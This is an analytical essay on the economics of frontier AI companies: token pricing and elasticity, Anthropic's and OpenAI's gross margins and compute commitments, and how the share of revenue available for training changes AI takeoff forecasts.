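The top 1% of spenders on Ramp, who provide about 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses there, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. If the price they paid fell by 30%, which is between the two companies' price declines, they bought about 29% more tokens. That implies an elasticity of roughly 0.7, close to Lisk's estimate from very different data.

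One month's figures don't deserve much weight, especially since customers caused part of the fall in price. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that companies were steering employees towards cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. A business that switches to a cheaper model pays a lower average price even if no seller has changed its prices.

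When customers switch to cheaper models, gross profit can fall sharply while gross margin barely changes. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens for its best model, which costs $2 to serve, and $1 for a small model that costs 50 cents. If the best model's share of tokens falls from 53% to 45% and total volume stays the same, gross margin falls only from 78% to 77%, but gross profit falls by 13%. To recover that profit, the company would need to sell about 15% more tokens at the new mix.

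### The $600 million reduction at Anthropic

Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's amended prospectus, lower prices on new model versions and discounts in customers' contracts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Higher usage more than made up for this.

At the old prices, the third quarter's sales would have brought in about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, so the price cuts averaged 3.4%. If Anthropic's gross margin would otherwise have been 85%, the cuts lowered it only to about 84.5%.

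How much gross profit Anthropic lost depends on what customers would have bought without the price cuts. If they would have bought just as much, the cuts reduced gross profit by the full $600 million and account for the entire $567 million operating loss. If the elasticity was 1, extra sales replaced all the lost revenue, and gross profit fell only by the roughly $90 million it cost to serve them. With Lisk's elasticity of 0.78, gross profit fell by roughly $200 million. Some of the discounts also went to customers who promised to spend a minimum amount, which should make later revenue safer.

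The effect may be larger in the fourth quarter. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut the price of reading input from the cache by 75%, from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens, according to Forkast. It left the main prices at $10 for input and $50 for output, so its flagship looks no cheaper on a price list that shows only those two.

The price cut is large for an AI agent with a long history. Take a request with 140,000 input tokens, 99.2% of them cached as in SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions, and assume a 500-token answer. The customer would have paid 17.5 cents before the change and 7.1 cents after, about 60% less. Cached tokens cost very little to serve, so Anthropic can probably still make money at the new price. But if coding agents account for much of its revenue, it will need much more volume to earn the same gross profit from them.

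Kharazian thinks Anthropic "probably has some pricing power," because all year businesses have paid it nearly twice as much per token as they paid OpenAI. He adds that this advantage is shrinking as OpenAI's low prices bring it a larger share of tokens.

### The price war in open-weight models

Prices are under the most pressure where many companies sell the same open-weight model. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and each of the 14 most widely offered open models had at least ten hosts. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. In China, the developers themselves are competing on price, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, according to Roytburg.

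Even here, prices haven't fallen to a single level near cost. Hosts often charge very different prices for the same model, and faster hosts tend to charge more. Some customers will evidently pay extra for speed or reliability, so a host can earn a margin without having trained a model.

So far, this price war has had a limited effect on the companies that train the best closed models. Closed models still handled about three quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, and only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open-weight or Chinese models. Lisk finds that a change in a closed product's price affects use of another closed product about 15 times as much as it affects use of an open one. So for most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic, the main alternative is another closed model.

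Luna's price cut suggests the two markets are starting to overlap at the low end of the price range. Friar said Luna now costs less than some Chinese open-weight models. If OpenAI can serve Luna profitably at that price, it can compete for routine work that would otherwise go to open models, earning a small profit per token on a very large volume. If it can't, it is using other revenue or investors' money to keep those customers.

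Friar would also like to charge businesses for completed work instead of by the token. A company that halved its serving costs would then keep the saving, because the customer would still pay the same amount per task. A rival could offer to do the task for less, but customers would find the offers harder to compare than prices per million tokens.

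## How much margins change a takeoff forecast

Assuming that all of an AI company's projected revenue pays for research compute means setting σ, the training share of revenue, to 1. None of the best-known takeoff models makes this assumption, but it is an easy mistake to make in a quick extrapolation. The size of the resulting error depends on whether revenue would have grown anyway or grows because the company trains better models.

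### When revenue grows regardless of training

Suppose revenue grows by a factor of G every year, however much the company spends on training. The forecaster expects the training budget to reach $30 billion when revenue does. With a σ of 1/3, revenue has to reach $90 billion first. In general, revenue has to grow by an extra factor of 1/σ. If that takes d years, then G<sup>d</sup> = 1/σ, and taking logarithms gives:

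**delay = ln(1/σ) ÷ ln G**

If revenue triples every year, the delay in this example is exactly one year. The table gives the delay in years for other values.

| σ | G = 1.5 | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 33% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times what it was a year earlier, according to Rijo. At that pace, the σ of 36% calculated for the first half of 2026 causes a delay of about five months, and the lowest estimate, 23%, causes one of seven months. But revenue grew only 47% between the second and third quarters. If it kept growing at that rate, which is 4.6-fold a year, the delays would be eight months and almost a year.

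The same margin causes a longer delay when growth is slower. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI has projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from roughly $36 billion in 2026. At that growth rate, about 77% a year, a company with a σ of 36% would be 1.8 years behind. The formula doesn't work for OpenAI in 2025 because its σ was negative, meaning it would have had no training budget without outside money.

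Delaying the training budget by a year usually delays AI capabilities by less than a year, because algorithms improve too. If better algorithms make each dollar of training three times as effective every year, and revenue also triples, the effective budget grows ninefold a year. A σ of 1/3 then delays capabilities by six months. The delay is somewhat longer if algorithms improve more slowly because the company can afford fewer experiments.

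A margin that changes over time also changes how fast the training budget grows. If a company's revenue starts at $10 billion and triples every year, a forecast with σ = 1 puts its training budget at $270 billion in year 3. With σ constant at 1/3, the budget reaches that level in year 4.

If σ instead rises from 1/3 to 2/3 over the three years and then stays there, the budget grows 3.8-fold a year and reaches $180 billion in year 3. It reaches $270 billion about four months later, so the rising margin removes most of the delay. If σ falls from 1/3 to 1/6, the budget grows 2.4-fold a year, reaches $45 billion in year 3, and takes another 20 months to reach $270 billion.

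If other costs are 20% of revenue, the first company's gross margin rises from 53% to 87% and the second's falls from 53% to 37%. In roughly a year, Anthropic's margin seems to have risen by about as much as the first company's.

### When revenue depends on the last training budget

Better models bring in customers, so a company that spends less on training should expect less revenue later. A simple way to include this is to make each year's revenue depend on the previous year's training budget:

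**R(next) = a(σR)<sup>β</sup>**

Here β is the percentage rise in next year's revenue for each 1% rise in the training budget, and a sets the scale. If β is below 1, revenue eventually settles at a level where it is the same from one year to the next. At that level:

**R = aσ<sup>β</sup>R<sup>β</sup>**

**R<sup>1−β</sup> = aσ<sup>β</sup>**

**R = a<sup>1/(1−β)</sup> × σ<sup>β/(1−β)</sup>**

Long-run revenue therefore scales with σ<sup>β/(1−β)</sup>. The exponent can be large because the effect of a low σ compounds. A low σ cuts the first training budget, which cuts the next year's revenue, which cuts the second training budget further. The exponent is the sum of these effects, β + β² + β³ + …, which equals β/(1−β).

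At β = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so revenue is proportional to σ. If a is 10 and amounts are in billions of dollars, a company that could spend all its revenue on training would settle at $100 billion a year (10 × √100). If it can spend only a third (σ = 1/3), it settles at $33 billion, of which $11 billion goes to training (10 × √11 is about 33). The training budget is a ninth of the $100 billion forecast because revenue is a third as large and only a third of it goes to training.

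At β = 0.8 the exponent is 4, so a σ of 1/3 reduces long-run revenue to 1/81 of the σ = 1 forecast and the training budget to 1/243. The gap takes many years to grow that large. The table shows revenue as a share of the σ = 1 forecast for a company that starts with the same revenue but has a σ of 1/3.

| β | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
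| 0.8 | 42% | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 4% | 0.4% | 0% |

At β = 1, the equation becomes R(next) = aσR, where a is the revenue that a dollar of training brings in the next year. Revenue is therefore multiplied by aσ every year. A low margin permanently lowers the growth rate, and the company shrinks if aσ is below 1.

In the example of three model generations based on Amodei's figures, a is 2 and the gross margin is 75%. With no other costs, revenue would grow 50% a year. If other costs take 20% of revenue, σ is 55% and growth falls to 10%. If the gross margin then drops to 70%, growth stops. Under Amodei's more optimistic figures, where a dollar of training brings in $4, growth stops at a gross margin of 45% with the same other costs.

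A forecast fitted to a company's past revenue avoids these errors unless σ changes.

### Which β fits today's figures

OpenAI's research and development spending grew by a factor of 2.46 from 2024 to 2025, and its revenue is expected to grow by a factor of 2.75 from 2025 to 2026, to $36 billion. If a stayed constant, that implies a β of about 1.1. Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while its total compute spending grew 4.3-fold, which gives a β of about 1.8. In the third quarter of 2026, its compute spending rose 77% and its revenue 47%, which gives a β of 0.67.

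These estimates are rough, and the first two are probably too high because they attribute all revenue growth to training, when some of it came from customers finding new uses for existing models. If OpenAI's revenue would have grown by half with no increase in research, its β falls to about 0.7. If revenue would have doubled anyway, β falls below 0.4. The figures look most like the β = 1 case, but a β of 0.5 in a market that was growing quickly by itself would fit them almost as well.

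β could also be above 1. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* argues that doubling compute can more than double output, because a company can use the extra compute to train a better model as well as run more copies of it. Revenue may rise by less than output if competition lowers prices. If β were still above 1, a company with enough revenue would grow faster every year, and one with too little would shrink. A lower σ would raise the revenue needed to avoid shrinking.

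Anthropic and OpenAI differ greatly in a, the revenue that follows each dollar of training. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so each dollar of training was followed by at least $8 of revenue. At β = 1, σ would have to fall below about 12% for Anthropic's growth to stop. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, and each dollar was followed by less than $2 of revenue. It would need a σ above 53% to grow without outside money, or above 29% if only the part it paid to Microsoft counts as training.

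### How outside finance changes the result

OpenAI can grow with a negative σ because investors pay for its training. It spent 147% of its 2025 revenue on research and development, researchers' pay included, so a forecaster who assumed σ = 1 might well have predicted too small a training budget. The budget with outside finance is σR + F. If β is 1, F is the same every year and aσ is below 1, revenue settles at:

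**R = aF ÷ (1 − aσ)**

The table shows the result when a is 2 and investors provide $10 billion a year. The last row uses OpenAI's 2025 figure.

| σ | Long-run revenue | Training budget |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 10% | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |
| −13% | $16 billion | $8 billion |

The same $10 billion from investors pays for two and a half times as much training in the first row as in the last, where some of the money has to cover marketing and administration. In all three cases, growth eventually stops unless investors provide more each year.

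Both companies have raised a lot of outside money. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September 2026. It went public in November at $83 a share, and the offering and $26 billion of private placements totaled more than $94 billion, according to *Anthropic's record-breaking IPO priced at $83 per share, higher than expected* (Wheatley, 2026). Some of that money went to existing shareholders who sold shares in the offering. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists about 801 million shares sold by the company itself, worth $66.5 billion at the offering price. Adding that and the private placements to the September figure would give Anthropic about $239 billion in available funds, before subtracting fees and spending since then.

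Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (Ward, 2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months of 30 September, and that about $213.8 billion is under agreements that the parties can still end or that depend on unmet conditions. Contracts without a fixed price could add another $150–175 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a later amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due within a year to $70.7 billion. The amount due within a year is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter.

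OpenAI's plans are on a similar scale. In a July presentation to a prospective computing partner, it projected spending $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February it had given investors a compute target of about $600 billion, though Stan notes that this may have covered fewer kinds of spending. The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than its business brought in over the period. That projected shortfall was down from about $305 billion in May, even though the compute figure was higher than in February. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction.

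If OpenAI's revenue grows steadily to $350 billion, it will total about $760 billion over those five years, nearly three times the projected cash burn. OpenAI is therefore relying on customers for most of the money, so a small error in its margin forecast would greatly change how much it needs from outside. Its gross margin in 2025 was 13 points below its forecast. If it missed by as much in every year of the plan, it would need about $99 billion, or 36%, more outside funding.

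### Why investors and lenders care about the margin

Anthropic's planned price range valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. A 5% annual return on that would require $70 billion in profit a year. If research compute takes 30% of revenue and other costs take 20%, a gross margin of 85% would produce this profit on revenue of $200 billion. A margin of 60% would require $700 billion, and at 50% no amount of revenue would be enough. If investors came to expect the lower margins, they would pay much less for new shares, so both F and σR would fall.

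Some lenders have written such conditions into their contracts. Broadcom, which supplies chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a dollar of rent paid this way becomes a debt of about $1.56 after five years at 9% and $1.90 at 13%. Some of Google's funding depends on revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose access to it just when weak sales made it most necessary. Amazon's credit line opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

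Fixed commitments make a fall in margin more dangerous. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that Google and Amazon can bill Anthropic for the difference if it spends less than it promised. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, or roughly $34 billion a year. Microsoft's contract is more lenient in that Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

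A harsh test of how much protection Anthropic has is to hold its revenue at the third-quarter level and its other cash costs constant until the end of 2030, while it pays the $451.6 billion of commitments due by then.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 288 |
| Commitments | 452 |
| Other cash costs | 78 |
| Shortfall | 242 |
| Available funds after the share sale | about 239 |

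The funds would cover almost the whole shortfall, even over four years without growth. But if prices also fell by 20% and customers bought no more than before, revenue would be $58 billion lower, and Anthropic would have to find that money too. The test leaves out interest, contracts without a fixed price and extra chips rented at short notice. However, Anthropic could end some of its agreements and pay part of its rent with Broadcom's notes.

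During such a shortage, Anthropic's research compute might not fall at first. The company would still have the chips, and with fewer customers to serve, researchers could use more of them. The cut would come later, when the cash ran out or Anthropic had to decide how much new capacity to order.

*Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, as saying, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." Rao thinks buying too little means losing customers and falling behind the best models. Amodei has said that the company plans for revenue near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can pay its bills even if demand disappoints.

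Planning this cautiously makes research depend even more on the margin. A company might expect revenue of $100 billion but order only as much compute as it could afford with $60 billion. If other costs take 20% of revenue, it orders $48 billion of compute. When the expected $100 billion arrives, serving customers at a margin of 85% takes $15 billion of that compute and leaves $33 billion for research. At a margin of 70%, serving takes $30 billion and leaves $18 billion. At 50%, serving everyone would take $50 billion, more than the company ordered. In the first two cases it would have profits to spend, but it could spend them on more research only by renting chips at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

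### Moving chips from customers to researchers

Moving chips from serving to research increases research compute most at a company with thin margins. The hypothetical company with revenue of $10 billion and a gross margin of 30% spends $7 billion on serving and $1 billion on research compute, so it could increase its research compute to eight times the current level if it stopped serving customers. With a margin of 80%, it spends $2 billion on serving and $6 billion on research compute, so the same move would increase research compute by only a third.

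For each dollar of compute it moved, the company would give up $1.43 of revenue at the lower margin and $5 at the higher one. Anthropic would have given up about $6.79 in the first half of 2026. Renting another chip would have cost it far less, even at a 50% premium for short notice. A profitable company would therefore move many chips only if it could not rent more at almost any price, or if it thought a few months' lead in research was worth more than its business.

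It would make sense to start by limiting use by customers who bring in little money. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spent $2.9 billion on free users in 2025, equal to 27% of what it paid Microsoft for research and development that year. If OpenAI limited free use, it would lose some future subscribers and advertising, but little immediate revenue.

Anthropic could probably afford to do much more than this in an emergency. Even with no revenue, its funds would cover its commitments and other costs at the third-quarter level for about two years. Serving took 27% to 50% of its compute in the first half of 2026, so moving every serving chip to research would have raised research compute by 37% to 100%. If compute triples every year, the company would get that much research compute three to eight months earlier, which is a real advantage in a close race.

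Anthropic might not be able to move every chip, though, because cloud companies may control the chips used for its marketplace sales, which bring in nearly half of its revenue. If it could move only half of its serving compute, the lower estimate of the gain would fall from 37% to about 18%.

The SpaceX contract has a different weakness because either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. SpaceX also owns a competing AI developer. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts the cost of an emergency move to other suppliers at $3–5 billion. A company that had just given up its revenue would struggle to find replacements. Anthropic's plan to set up its own data centres, described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), should give it more control over how it uses its chips.

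Hardware is less of an obstacle for Anthropic than for many companies, because it uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips and has spent years writing software that can switch all three between training and serving. Decisions about reallocating them can also be quick. In the interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, the host mentions that Anthropic at one point held daily meetings about who should get compute.

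*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) separates inference done as part of training from inference for outside users. Chips that suit only inference could still do the part of training that is inference, but chips that serve users from many sites would be of little use for the final stage of a very large training run.

### The best division of compute

A company also has a commercial reason not to devote nearly all its chips to either training or inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an analysis by Erdil, starts from the fact that more training can often replace inference. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same quality by about 90%.

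Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it used 10 units for training, it could give customers the same quality with 10 units for inference, reducing its total from 101 to 20. A company that used 100 units for training and 1 for inference could save just as much by cutting training to 10 units and raising inference to 10. When multiplying training compute by some factor divides the inference compute needed by the same factor, total compute is always lowest when the two are equal.

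The trade-off might not be so even. Let x be the number of tenfold increases in training needed to get y tenfold reductions in inference. At the cheapest division, a small shift in either direction saves nothing, because the extra training costs exactly as much as the inference it replaces:

**x × training compute = y × inference compute**

**training's share of the total = y ÷ (x + y)**

If ten times as much training cuts inference by 99%, x is 1, y is 2, and training should get two thirds of the compute. A company with 300 units should then use 200 for training and 100 for inference. If it split them equally instead, it could get the same quality with about 283 units by using 26% more for training and 37% less for inference. Training should get ten times as much compute as inference only if y is ten times x, and Erdil finds no evidence of a trade-off that lopsided.

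OpenAI and Anthropic both fit this prediction. About 62% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 was for research and development, and Anthropic used between 50% and 73% of its compute for research in the first half of 2026. These figures test the prediction only loosely, because research compute includes experiments and internal tools as well as training the models that customers use.

Erdil's calculation finds the cheapest way to deliver a given quality to a known number of customers. It assumes that the company can predict demand, which Rao and Amodei say is very hard, and that it still has known ways to trade training for inference. It also gives no extra value to reaching the next model first. A company that expected AI to speed up its own research might reasonably devote a much larger share to training than this rule gives.

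Few companies earn enough from sales alone to spend as much on research compute as on serving. Doing so means paying the serving cost, (1 − m)R, twice, plus other costs of oR, so the gross margin m must be at least (1 + o)/2. If other costs are 20% of revenue, the minimum is 60%. Anthropic's other costs were about half of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so it needed a margin of about 75%, close to the lowest estimate of its margin with free users included. OpenAI's marketing and administration alone took 56% of revenue in 2025, so it needed a margin of at least 78%, but its margin was 43%.
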